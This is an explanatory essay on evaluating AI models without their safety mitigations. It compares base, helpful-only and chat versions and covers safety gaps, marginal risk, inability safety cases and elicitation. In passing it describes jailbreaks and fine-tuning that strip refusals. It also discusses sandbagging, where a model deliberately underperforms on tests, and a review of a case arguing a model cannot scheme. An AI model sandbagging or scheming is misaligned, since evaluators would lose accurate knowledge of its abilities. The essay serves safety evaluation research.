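# Testing AI models without their safety mitigations: what it reveals and whether an API is enough

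## What a model without safety mitigations is

A large language model is a program that produces text one piece at a time, predicting each piece from the text before it. The companies that build the most capable models train them to refuse dangerous requests, such as requests for help making a biological weapon or breaking into a computer network. They also add filters that block some of what the training misses. These measures are called safeguards, or safety mitigations. A model without safety mitigations is a version that lacks some or all of them. Companies keep such versions for testing and sometimes lend them to outside evaluators. When anyone can download a model, other people make such versions themselves.

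Testers want these versions because a refusal is ambiguous. When a chatbot declines to explain how to grow a pathogen, testers don't learn whether it could have done so correctly. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, on how developers test their models, lists distinguishing refusal from lack of capability among the practices that make comparisons between models accurate. A model that never refuses removes that ambiguity, though it may introduce others, depending on how it was made.

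### How developers build an assistant

Developers first collect a huge number of examples from the internet, remove duplicates and filter out some harmful material. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, developers can also filter out examples that contain dangerous knowledge. They then pretrain the model on billions or trillions of examples. When the model makes mistakes, an algorithm adjusts its weights, which are the strengths of the connections between its artificial neurons. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. It produces a base model, which continues text and has not been trained to follow instructions.

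Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. OpenAI set the pattern in 2022 with InstructGPT, a version of its base model GPT-3. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* describes the process. People wrote demonstrations of good answers, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on them, which means training it further on this much smaller set of data. People then ranked the model's outputs, and OpenAI used the rankings for more training. Developers have since added reasoning training, in which they reward the model for correct answers to problems in mathematics or code. The model learns to write out intermediate steps, a "chain of thought", before it answers. This stage makes the model considerably more capable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes recent gains increasingly to post-training and to extra computation at the time of use, and less to making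 models larger. A base model therefore lacks some of the finished assistant's skills as well as its refusals.

Refusal training is also part of post-training. Developers reward the model for declining dangerous requests and for answering harmless ones. The result is the chat model, which is the version users normally get. Its refusal behavior is encoded in the weights, so any copy of the weights includes it.

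The remaining safeguards are outside the model's weights. Separate models called classifiers screen prompts and outputs and block those they flag as dangerous. The developer also monitors use and can close accounts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published with the model in July, gives a typical list for chemical and biological risks: real-time classifiers, controls on who may be exempted from them, a bug bounty and threat intelligence, rapid responses to newly found ways around the safeguards, and security against theft of the weights. Developers combine these safeguards so that if one fails, others still work. The second key update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this strategy defence-in-depth.

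### How three versions respond to one prompt

Fortune (2022) reported that GPT-3, when asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, might well begin writing similar phrases. In OpenAI's own demonstration, it went on to ask for explanations of gravity, relativity and the big bang, all for a six-year-old. This was consistent with its training. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) explains that GPT-3 was trained to predict the next word. On a web page, a request like that could easily belong to a list of similar ones. Given the same prompt, InstructGPT answered that people went to the moon, took pictures of what they saw and sent them back to earth.

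A helpful-only model, which has been trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones, would answer much as the chat model does, since the request contains nothing to refuse. When a request is dangerous, the chat model declines it, while the helpful-only model attempts an answer. The base model's response is harder to predict. It might extend the list, write an answer or write a refusal, because text from the internet contains all of these.

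Researchers who want answers from a base model therefore have to write a prompt that an answer would naturally continue. For its refusal tests, *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) wrote each request as a line in a script, supplied a short opening for the assistant's line, and had Olmo-3-7B-Base, a small base model, continue it. The tests used 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones that resemble unsafe ones, with eight responses to each. A separate model labeled refusal and harm independently, because a response that doesn't refuse may not have complied either. In any test of a base model, a response that rambles without addressing a dangerous question is neither a refusal nor evidence of dangerous ability.

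### Four versions that studies call unmitigated

People often use "base model" for any version without safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines the base model as the product of pretraining, but elsewhere it describes releasing a model as giving others access to "the base model", which seems to mean whatever model the developer publishes. At least four different things are called unmitigated models, and they don't all have the same safeguards.

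A true base model has had no refusal training, but it may still have safety mitigations from pretraining. If the developer removed texts on a dangerous subject from the training data, the model will have learned less about it. Developers can also build other safety measures into pretraining. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) tests such measures, including one that stops generation when the model produces a token that marks text as harmful.

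Anthropic states that its helpful-only version of Claude Opus 5 "does not include any safeguards". That is a fair description of refusal training and classifiers, but it is less clearly true of the training data. A helpful-only model normally comes from the same pretraining as the chat model, so it would inherit any gaps that data filtering left. The term "helpful-only" can also cover models made in different ways. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 describes helpful-only snapshots as models from which the company had removed safeguards and harmlessness training, whereas another developer might mean a model that never had such training.

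Switching off a chat model's outer safeguards is a more modest change. The classifiers no longer block anything, but the model may still refuse requests because its refusal training remains in the weights. Developers can also switch off only some of the classifiers. In June 2026 Anthropic released one model in two configurations. Claude Fable 5, for general use, has additional safeguards that block work in high-risk areas of biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5, for trusted partners, has the relevant safeguards lifted. Other safeguards may remain in Mythos 5, so testing it doesn't necessarily show how the model would behave without any.

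Another kind is an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, that someone has trained to stop refusing requests. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* does this to chat models from the Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 families and compares each with its original. The safety gap is the difference in effective dangerous capability between the two. The modified model keeps the skills it gained in post-training, except where removing the refusals damaged them. It also still lacks any knowledge the developer left out, until someone teaches it that material.

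| Version | Training | Safeguards left in the weights | Safeguards left around the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Pretraining only | Data filtering or other pretraining measures, if the developer used them | Usually none |
| Helpful-only model | Pretraining, instruction training and usually reasoning training | The same pretraining measures | Usually none during tests |
| Chat model with outer safeguards off | Pretraining and full post-training | Pretraining measures and refusal training | Classifiers off, wholly or for some subjects; monitoring and access controls may remain |
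| Open-weight model with refusals trained away | Pretraining and full post-training, then changes by whoever downloaded it | Pretraining measures and any refusal training that survives | None that the developer controls |

A poor score on a test of dangerous knowledge means something different in each row. The base model may have the knowledge but fail to treat the prompt as a question. The chat model with its classifiers off may be refusing to answer. Neither explanation is likely for a helpful-only model, so a poor score is better evidence of inability, provided that the testers did enough elicitation, which means using prompts, tools or further training to draw out a model's best performance. Without it, testers can miss a latent capability, something the model can do but does not show in normal use, in any of the four.

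Policy documents use a simpler pair of terms. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) defines a pre-mitigation evaluation as a test of dangerous capabilities before any safety intervention, and a post-mitigation evaluation as a test of whether the safety measures work, including against people trying to defeat them. It summarizes their position paper, *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025). Many developers' safety frameworks use the same distinction. They specify capabilities that would pose an intolerable risk without sufficient safeguards, and the Frontier Model Forum notes that some then require a second assessment with the mitigations in place.

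Models with similar knowledge can differ widely in how often they comply with harmful requests. Bowen and colleagues tested several 2024 chat models, all since superseded, on chemistry questions that were relevant to weapons but mild enough not to set off filters. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both scored between 70 and 75%. When the group rewrote the questions as requests an attacker might make, GPT-4o complied with about half of them and o1 with fewer than 15%. The group had no access to pre-mitigation versions, so they estimated capability by putting harmless-looking questions to the released models. This works only if performance on such questions is a good guide to performance on dangerous ones.

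### How users could reach what safeguards hide

Few members of the public will use a developer's helpful-only model, but its test results matter to them because people can access the same capabilities in other ways.

The simplest way to get past a model's refusals is a jailbreak, a request worded so that the model answers something it was trained to refuse. This requires only ordinary access. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that jailbreaks have become more difficult but still sometimes succeed. Some developers also let customers fine-tune a model by training it further on their own data, which can weaken its refusals whether or not the customer intends it.

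Someone who has a model's weights has the most freedom. They can run the model without classifiers screening its output or anyone monitoring its use, and they can retrain it however they like. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, while getting those of any other model requires a theft or a leak. If a developer finds a problem in an open-weight model after release, it cannot recall the copies.

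Unmitigated versions vary in how closely they match what someone would get through these routes. A chat model with its classifiers off resembles what a user has after getting past the filters but not the refusals. A helpful-only model is closer to what a thief could make from stolen weights with some further training. A base model doesn't closely resemble either, unless the attacker can also post-train it.

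### Using a model through an API and holding its weights

Most people use the leading models through an application programming interface (API). Their software sends a prompt to the developer's servers, which run the model and return the answer. Because the weights stay on those servers, the developer can record and filter exchanges, limit the number of requests and withdraw the model. It has none of these powers over a copy of the weights that someone else holds.

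APIs can expose more or less of a model. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into three levels. With black-box access, an evaluator can send prompts and read outputs, sometimes including the chain of thought, but can't see the model's internals. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words, or the ability to fine-tune the model on the evaluator's own data. White-box access exposes everything, including the activations (the intermediate values the model computes as it handles a prompt) and the gradients (the values a training algorithm uses to decide how to change each weight). Most current outside evaluations use black-box access, according to the glossary of *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026).

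Terms for levels of access are not yet standard. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a proposal for investigating incidents, defines grey-box access as having a deployed system's logs, system prompts and tool records, but no view into the model. A company that builds a customer-service bot on someone else's model would have grey-box access by that definition, but mostly black-box access by Charnock and colleagues' definition. Their scheme is more useful for capability tests because it classifies access by what an evaluator can do with the model.

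How much access an evaluator has is also independent of which version is being tested. Charnock and colleagues count both helpful-only models and switched-off classifiers as black-box access, since an evaluator can query such a model without seeing inside it. Someone who downloads an open-weight chat model has white-box access to a model that still refuses harmful requests. A developer can also give deeper access without handing over the weights. Under structured access, which limits what the user can do, see or copy, an API can offer some grey-box and white-box tools.

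Any test of an unmitigated model raises two questions. The first is what the results show about the capabilities users could reach if the safeguards failed or someone removed them. The second is whether API access is enough to run the test or the evaluator needs the weights.

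## Why test a model without its safeguards: the argument and its assumptions

If a model completes a task in a test, it can do at least that much. A failure is much weaker evidence, because a better prompt, better tools or further training might have produced a success. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) therefore treat test results as lower bounds on ability. Deciding whether a model is safe to release requires an upper bound, which they argue tests of behavior can't provide.

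One example shows how far a lower bound can fall below what a model can do. CyberSecEval 2 tests whether models can find and exploit software vulnerabilities, including buffer overflows, which let an attacker write past the memory a program has set aside. GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, at first exploited only 5% of the benchmark's buffer overflows. Project Naptime then ran the same model with new scaffolding, which is software that gives a model tools and organizes its work. The model exploited 71% of the vulnerabilities in a single attempt and all of them when it had several.

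The argument for testing unmitigated models starts from a smaller aim. To judge the risk of misuse, testers don't need to know everything a model could do. They need to know what people could get it to do, and they can find out if they are better at elicitation than any attacker. Barnett and Thiergart suggest giving testers something attackers lack, such as a model that has had no safety training or the means to fine-tune one for dangerous tasks. The reasoning runs as follows:

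1. A score reflects only what the tester managed to elicit, so the model's ability may be higher.
2. Refusals lower a chat model's score on dangerous questions without showing that it couldn't have answered them.
3. Determined users may get past the refusals, so they may reach more than the chat model's score suggests.
4. A tester with an unmitigated version has no refusals to get past and can put all the effort into getting good answers.
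5. If no user is likely to do better than this tester, the tester's score approximates the most that users could reach.

In this argument, C is the chat model's score, U is the best score users could reach with that model, and H is the helpful-only version's score. U is at least as high as C, since a user could repeat whatever the tester did. The argument works only if U is also no higher than H, so that C ≤ U ≤ H. Then, if H is low, users can't score high whether or not the safeguards work. If H is high, U could lie anywhere between C and H, depending on how well the safeguards work.

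### What has to be true for the argument to work

The argument depends on refusal training hiding a model's abilities rather than erasing them. If training erased some ability, the helpful-only score would overstate what a jailbreak of the chat model could produce. That error would be on the cautious side, and someone who held the weights might be able to train the ability back. The comparison is also less direct than the term "pre-mitigation" suggests. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* points out that developers may train a model to refuse while also training it to do other things. In that case, there is no finished version without refusals, so the developer has to build a helpful-only model for the test, and that model may differ from the chat model in more than its refusals.

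Removing the safeguards must not damage the model. Damage would lower H, possibly below what a user gets from a jailbreak that leaves the model's skills intact, and the result would be falsely reassuring. Testing an undamaged base model can also make H too low, because the model may lack skills that post-training adds.

Testers must also elicit a model's capabilities at least as well as determined users could, and the work this takes depends on who those users are. In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) accept limited elicitation when the concern is unsophisticated attackers. For sophisticated attackers, they want testers to use the best known methods, repeating prompting, fine-tuning and scaffolding until spurious failures stop and further rounds bring little improvement. Even then, testers may not match what a state could elicit by training the model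 on a private database of software vulnerabilities. Barnett and Thiergart think testers can probably outperform amateurs but perhaps not nation-states, whose abilities are hard to assess because the relevant information is classified. In 2024 they considered it extremely likely that existing tests were missing attack routes or failing to bring out what models could do.

Finally, later tools and fine-tuning must add little to what the testers achieved. A score describes a model on the day of the test, and the Naptime result shows that new scaffolding can improve the score without any change to the model's weights. This is a particular problem for open-weight models, which the developer can't withdraw. Barnett and Thiergart write that attackers who have the weights are on essentially the same footing as the evaluators. The evaluators then lose the advantage that the argument relies on, and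 H is only another lower bound.

### Telling refusals apart from weak elicitation

Refusals and weak elicitation both lower scores, and removing safeguards corrects only for refusals. Good scaffolding does little for a model that declines the task. The jump from 5% to 71% came from scaffolding, so a helpful-only GPT-4 Turbo in the original set-up would presumably have done about as badly as the ordinary one.

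A tester can separate the effect of refusals from that of weak elicitation by testing both the chat model and the helpful-only version, each with plain prompts and again with full tools. The difference between versions under the same set-up estimates how much refusals lower the score, and the difference between set-ups for the same version estimates how much weak elicitation lowers it. Fine-tuning on examples of a dangerous task makes the two effects harder to separate, because it can remove refusals and teach the task at once. If a chat model's score jumps after such training, the tester needs another comparison, for example with a copy trained only to comply with requests.

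A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Goemans and colleagues treat this separately from ordinary under-elicitation, and they thought 2024 models were very unlikely to be capable of it. Removing a model's refusals would not stop it from sandbagging. Fine-tuning the model on correct answers might, but only for tasks where the testers have those answers.

### An invented example

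In this invented example, a tester asks three versions of one model the same 100 questions about a dangerous subject. The chat model refuses 80 and gets 14 of the other 20 right, which is 14% of all the questions and 70% of those it answered. The helpful-only version answers everything and gets 70 right. The base model gets 55 right.

The 56-point difference between the chat model and the helpful-only version is the safety gap on this test. If the two versions are equally capable, refusals account for all of it. The gap doesn't measure how hard it would be for a user to recover those 56 answers, and a tester with better tools might have got more than 70 correct answers from the helpful-only version. If these were multiple-choice questions with four options, the chat model's 14% would be well below the 25% expected from guessing, which should make a tester suspect refusals.

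It is tempting to read the matching 70% figures as proof that refusal training left the model's knowledge alone. They are weak evidence of that. With only 20 answers, a 95% confidence interval for the chat model's accuracy runs from about 48% to 85%. The 20 questions it answered may also be easier than the 80 it refused, since questions closer to real weapons work could well be both more alarming and more difficult. The helpful-only version's total of 70 is compatible with either case:

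| | 20 questions the chat model answered | 80 questions it refused | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model | 14 | 0 | 14 |
| Helpful-only version, if the refused questions are equally hard | 14 | 56 | 70 |
| Helpful-only version, if the refused questions are harder | 18 | 52 | 70 |

If the refused questions are harder, the helpful-only version answers four more questions correctly than the chat model does, counting only those the chat model answered. Refusal training may have reduced the chat model's ability, or the chat model may have given vague answers instead of refusing outright. A difference of four questions could also be chance. Testers can only notice the difference if they compare the versions question by question.

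Whether the refused questions are harder matters more when testers have no helpful-only version and must estimate its score. They might assume that the chat model would also get 70% of the 80 refused questions right, for a total of 70. If it could get only 40% of them right, the total would be 14 + 32 = 46. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* could make a similar error. It multiplies how often a model responds to dangerous questions by how well it does on harmless ones, which in this example might be 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14. The paper acknowledges that the product may be too high if models are worse at answering dangerous questions.

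The base model's score of 55 is harder to interpret. It may be 15 points below the helpful-only version's because post-training added skill, or because the base model knew the answers but didn't treat some prompts as questions. The base model also scored 41 points above the chat model, but this doesn't show which is more capable, because the chat model refused most of the test. If a jailbreak or retraining could bring the chat model up to the helpful-only version's level, using the base model to estimate what users could unlock would give a figure at least 15 points too low.

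Refusal rates would not have shown how dangerous the model was either. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for measuring dangerous capabilities, measures knowledge, resistance to attack and severity of harm separately, because a model may refuse to share hazardous facts it knows, or refuse most requests but give usable help on a few. The chat model here refused 80% of the time and gave 14 correct answers. How much those answers matter depends on what they were and whether the person asking could have found them elsewhere.

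### The case for testing what people actually get

If someone with a search engine and no AI could get 65 of the 100 questions right, the helpful-only version's score of 70 would look much less alarming. Critics of worst-case testing make this point, and they add that the public doesn't have access to the helpful-only version anyway. People use a chat model behind classifiers and monitoring, for particular purposes in particular settings.

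Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argue that for most kinds of misuse, nobody can say whether a model is safe without specifying where and how it is deployed. A phishing email, they note, is an ordinary email whose malice is in the web page or attachment it leads to. The model has no access to that content, so it could refuse reliably only by refusing to write emails. The best defenses are email scanners and lists of blocked addresses, which work on phishing from any source. On biological weapons, they argue that information on creating pathogens is readily available online, and that would-be attackers face harder problems in obtaining materials, growing cells without killing them or infecting themselves, and spreading the result. On this view, a high score on written questions may be weak evidence that a model is dangerous.

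Others make the same objection to testing any model in isolation. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) notes that benchmark scores often fail to predict how systems perform in real deployments, where safety depends on who is using them and why. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) cites the safety engineer Nancy Leveson's stronger claim that statements about the safety of software are meaningless without its context. According to *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), connecting models to tools and running them as agents exposes risks that are hard to see when testers examine the model alone. A test of a helpful-only model on its own could therefore miss risks that a test of the deployed product would catch.

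The search-engine comparison is known as marginal risk. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) define it for open-weight models as the extra risk to society compared with closed models, existing technology or another reference point. They ask analysts to identify the threat and the likely attackers, describe the risk and defenses that exist without the model, give evidence of what the model adds, consider how easily new defenses could counter that added risk, and state their assumptions. They checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. Those six couldn't show on their own that open-weight models had increased the risk, though being incomplete didn't make them wrong.

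Their two analyses reached different conclusions. They judged the marginal risk low for automated detection of software vulnerabilities, because attackers already had such tools and defenders could use the models too. They judged it considerable for sexual images of real people made without consent, because open-weight image models made these images much easier to produce, people had already suffered harm, and good defenses were hard to find. The finding on vulnerabilities describes early 2024, and they warned that marginal risk would change as models improved. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* reports that recent models have become better at discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities, so that analysis needs to be redone.

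The answer also depends on the baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* finds that developers are inconsistent about whether they compare a new model with a world without modern AI or with the riskiest models already available. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, from the policy research institute GovAI, considers marginal risk sensible in general but warns against measuring it from competitors' models. Each release might then add only a little risk to the one before, while the total grows unnoticed. Fixing the baseline at a past date avoids this. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* quotes a threshold for biological and chemical risk that a model meets if it gives novices meaningful help beyond the tools available in 2021.

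### Why safeguards don't settle the question

Defenders of worst-case testing reply that safeguards sometimes fail, and that nobody can say how strong they need to be without knowing what they hold back. In the invented example, the deployed chat model scores 14%. It would score the same if the helpful-only version had scored 16%, in which case a perfect jailbreak would yield only two more answers. Modest safeguards might be enough for that model, but probably not for one that could supply another 56.

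The capability thresholds in developers' safety frameworks follow this reasoning. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, which the company has since replaced, a model's post-mitigation score determined whether OpenAI could deploy it, and its pre-mitigation score determined how well OpenAI had to protect it from theft. That division makes sense, since a thief could run the model without the developer's classifiers.

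Worst-case testing is also compatible with much of what its critics want. Narayanan and Kapoor would use red teaming, in which testers play the attacker, as an early warning of what adversaries will soon be able to do, and they call for stronger attack tools to make it informative. Refusals would interfere with that work. Marginal risk concerns what testers compare a model with, and they can make that comparison using any version of the model. The Frontier Model Forum describes a trial in which novices attempt simulated versions of the main steps of a biological attack, some with a model and some without. If both groups have the internet and the first group also has a helpful-only model, the difference between their results estimates the unmitigated model's marginal contribution.

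That is the right comparison for an open-weight release, since users can remove the safeguards, but it won't cover everything that happens later. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) cites DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model, as a case where a baseline comparison at release leaves the eventual harm uncertain. Better reasoning makes misuse more practical if jailbreaks still work, and further fine-tuning can weaken the protections again.

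The critics are right that these tests don't measure harm. A regulator can't tell from a helpful-only score of 70 how many people would try to misuse the model, whether they could get past its safeguards, or what they would do in a laboratory afterwards. A low score is more useful, because if the model can't help an attacker even without safeguards, the regulator doesn't need to answer those questions.

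### How an inability safety case uses the tests

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The nuclear power and aviation industries have long used them. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) adapted the idea to AI and compared the possible arguments to reasons why a robber won't steal a diamond. An inability argument is like saying that the robber is an infant, so the diamond is safe wherever the robber goes. If the robber is in jail instead, the diamond's safety depends on the jail, as in a control argument. Goemans and colleagues define inability as the claim that a system is "not capable of X, even absent any safeguards". A chat model's refusals can't support that claim, so it has to be tested on a model without mitigations.

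Clymer and colleagues set out the argument in steps. A red team works out how users, or the AI system itself, could cause a catastrophe if the system had no restrictions, for instance if anyone could download it. The team then designs proxy tasks that are safe to run and that a model would be able to do if it could carry out the dangerous plans. The developer fine-tunes the model on these tasks and shows that it still fails. The developer also has to argue that fine-tuning would have brought out the ability if the model had it, that the model will remain incapable while in use, and that the red team was "sufficiently competitive" with real attackers.

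The argument relies heavily on fine-tuning with human demonstrations. If a model still fails at a task after training on many correct examples, inability is a more plausible explanation than a bad prompt. Failure after reinforcement learning is weaker evidence, because that method rewards successes and the model may never have produced one. Demonstrations can also mislead, because there may be too few of them or the model may be able to do the task only by a method the demonstrators didn't use.

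Goemans and colleagues work through a safety case about cyberattacks. One risk they consider is that a model could raise a technical non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice at finding or exploiting vulnerabilities in critical infrastructure. The proxy tasks are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver breaks into a test system to find a hidden string. To set the pass mark, testers need to know how well non-experts and apprentices do with only internet search, so even an argument about worst-case ability includes a marginal comparison. The template also lists "defeaters", or ways the argument could fail. One is that evaluators under commercial pressure might choose tasks the model does badly on.

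Because red teams will miss things, Clymer and colleagues want a margin of safety. Testers also try easier versions of each task, and the developer claims inability only if the model fails at versions much easier than the dangerous one. The margin is meant to cover later advances in scaffolding. Its size is a matter of judgment, and an improvement from 5% to 100% on one benchmark would use up much of it.

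The case must also state which version of the system it covers. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examined Google DeepMind's argument that a model was incapable of scheming (secretly working against its developers). The reviewers could not tell whether "AI model" meant the language model alone or also its scaffolding, tools and guardrails. The difference matters because a claim of inability that covers a system with guardrails is partly a claim about control.

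Clymer and colleagues rate inability arguments as potentially strong but weakly scalable, because a model able to automate half of cognitive work would probably also have some dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's recent models fit that expectation. OpenAI concluded at their release that neither o3 nor o4-mini reached its "High" threshold in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. By December 2025, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025), it was planning as though every new model could reach "High" in cybersecurity. GPT-5 had scored 27% on a capture-the-flag exercise in August, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. Once a model crosses such a threshold, its developer has to argue from control, meaning that safeguards prevent the model from causing harm. Tests without the safeguards then indicate which capabilities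 they must block, but the developer also has to test with the safeguards on to find out whether they work.

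## Experiments comparing base models with their chat versions

A base model has had no refusal training, so testing it may reveal dangerous abilities that a chat model hides. How well this works depends on how much of the finished model's ability comes from pretraining, and on whether the developer built safeguards into pretraining. Experiments from 2023 suggested that post-training added little ability. Since then, developers have made reasoning training a large part of their work, and some have begun to filter dangerous material out of the pretraining data.

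### GPT-4's exam scores

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compared the base version of GPT-4 with a version further trained on people's rankings, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). On the multiple-choice parts of a collection of exams, the base model averaged 73.7% and the RLHF model averaged 74.0%. OpenAI took this as a sign that post-training doesn't substantially alter the base model's capability.

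The prompts gave the base model a lot of help. Each began with questions from a similar exam, followed by explanations and correct answers, and ended with the new question, so a model that only continues text would almost certainly produce an explanation and an answer next. OpenAI did not compare the two versions on free-response questions, because its method for those probably favored a model that follows instructions.

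Averaging also hides differences between exams. The RLHF model scored 71.7% on AP Chemistry, compared with 58.3% for the base model, and was 12 points ahead on a chemistry olympiad paper, but the base model was 9 points ahead on AP Calculus. AP Chemistry has 60 multiple-choice questions, so the gap is eight questions, and some of it could be chance. Still, using the base model to estimate the finished model's chemistry score would have given too low a figure.

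The comparison therefore supports using a base model to test knowledge with multiple-choice questions, provided the prompt includes worked examples. It doesn't show whether a base model is suitable for testing the ability to write a laboratory protocol or break into a network, which are closer to what a malicious user would want.

### The claim that post-training mostly changes style

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis as a general explanation for results like OpenAI's. The hypothesis is that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities during pretraining, and that alignment (the paper's word for the training that turns a model into an assistant) mainly teaches it what format to use with people.

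If that is right, a little training should be enough to make a good assistant. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, a base model from Meta, on 1,000 prompts and answers, without reinforcement learning. They chose 750 from community websites and assembled the rest by hand. Crowd workers then compared the new model's answers to 300 prompts with those of other assistants. They rated its answers as equal or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4 and 65% with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF.

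Those assistants had different base models, so differences in pretraining could explain part of the result. The comparison with Alpaca 65B is cleaner because Zhou and colleagues built both models from the same LLaMA weights. They trained Alpaca 65B on 52,000 examples, but the crowd workers tended to prefer the model trained on 1,000.

In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin and colleagues (2023) tested base models without further training. They gave the models a system prompt (standing instructions) and as few as three examples of good answers, using the same examples for every request. With strong base models such as Mistral-7b and Llama-2-70b, this method outperformed the fine-tuned versions in the paper's evaluation.

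These results mean that a tester with access to a base model can use a short prompt or a small dataset to get it to answer questions, without the developer's full post-training. An attacker who has the base model's weights can do the same. The examples need to be chosen carefully, though, because they may teach the model to refuse. Zhou and colleagues included 13 training examples that partly or fully rejected a harmful request, and their model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts, including 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. A tester who uses a public dataset should check it for refusals.

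It is unclear whether the hypothesis is true. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) objects that both studies show only that superficial methods can work to a certain degree, not how much of alignment is superficial. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) points out that terms such as "knowledge" and "capabilities" lack precise definitions. Supporters of the hypothesis also make different claims. Some stress how few examples a model needs, others how few of its parameters have to change, and others that a prompt is enough.

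Zhou and colleagues also measured which answers people preferred on requests such as planning a trip. People may prefer a pleasant, well-organized answer even if the model that wrote it would fail at a difficult problem. Reasoning training targets difficult problems, so it is a harder test of the idea that post-training adds little.

### Counting success over many attempts

A single attempt can badly understate a base model's abilities, since much of its output may be nonsense or in the wrong format. Researchers therefore often let a model try each problem many times and check whether any attempt is right. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds.

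Running exactly k attempts on each problem gives a noisy estimate. Researchers instead run a larger number, n, count the correct ones, c, and calculate:

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of possible sets of k attempts with no correct answer, so subtracting it from 1 gives the share with at least one. The benchmark score is the average over its problems.

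Suppose a model makes 10 attempts at a problem and gets 2 right. For a single attempt, the formula gives 1 − 8/10, or 20%. For five attempts, there are 252 ways to choose five from the ten, and 56 of them include neither correct answer. Pass@5 is therefore 1 − 56/252, or about 78%.

Which of two models scores higher can depend on k, the number of attempts at each problem. In a hypothetical set of 100 problems, a base model has a 5% chance per attempt of solving each of 90 problems and no chance on the other 10. Its reasoning-trained version has a 50% chance on each of 80 problems and no chance on the other 20. With one attempt per problem, the base model solves 4.5% on average and the trained version 40%. With 100 attempts, the base model solves about 89% and the trained version about 80%.

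### What reasoning training adds

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in real models in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They asked whether reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards teaches a model to solve new problems or makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve. In this kind of training, a program checks each answer and rewards the correct ones.

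For mathematics, the researchers compared base models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 families with versions that had gone straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. The code and image tests started from models that already had some post-training, so only the mathematics results concern true base models. The researchers gave both versions the same prompt without worked examples and sampled up to 1,024 answers per problem.

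The trained models were well ahead on a single attempt. The base models caught up somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts and usually overtook them. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. On the 30 problems of the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model also solved.

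The group also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves and tested it at intervals on 821 competition problems that they had held out of the training:

| Version of Qwen2.5-7B | Solved in one attempt | Solved at least once in 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| After 150 training steps | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| After 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| After 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Yue and colleagues attribute this to how the training works. Training can only reward answers the model produces, and the model mostly produces answers that its pretraining already made likely. Training then makes the successful ones even more likely. The model stops producing some rarer lines of reasoning, including ones that would have solved other problems.

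Some of the base model's correct answers could be lucky guesses, since every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999 and a model with a thousand attempts will sometimes guess right. Yue and colleagues removed the questions that seemed guessable and read the working for the hardest ones that remained. Leaving out one ambiguous case, they found at least one valid solution for five of the six hard problems that the base model had answered correctly. The check was small, but it suggests that guessing doesn't explain most of the result.

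But some of their results don't fully support their summary. When they compared six training algorithms on the same 821 problems, three of the trained models scored slightly higher than the base model at 256 attempts, between 69.2% and 69.7%. On MATH500, an easier benchmark, all six scored slightly higher than the base model. These differences are tiny, so the base and trained models are better described as about level. The clear decline appeared when they continued training with one of the algorithms.

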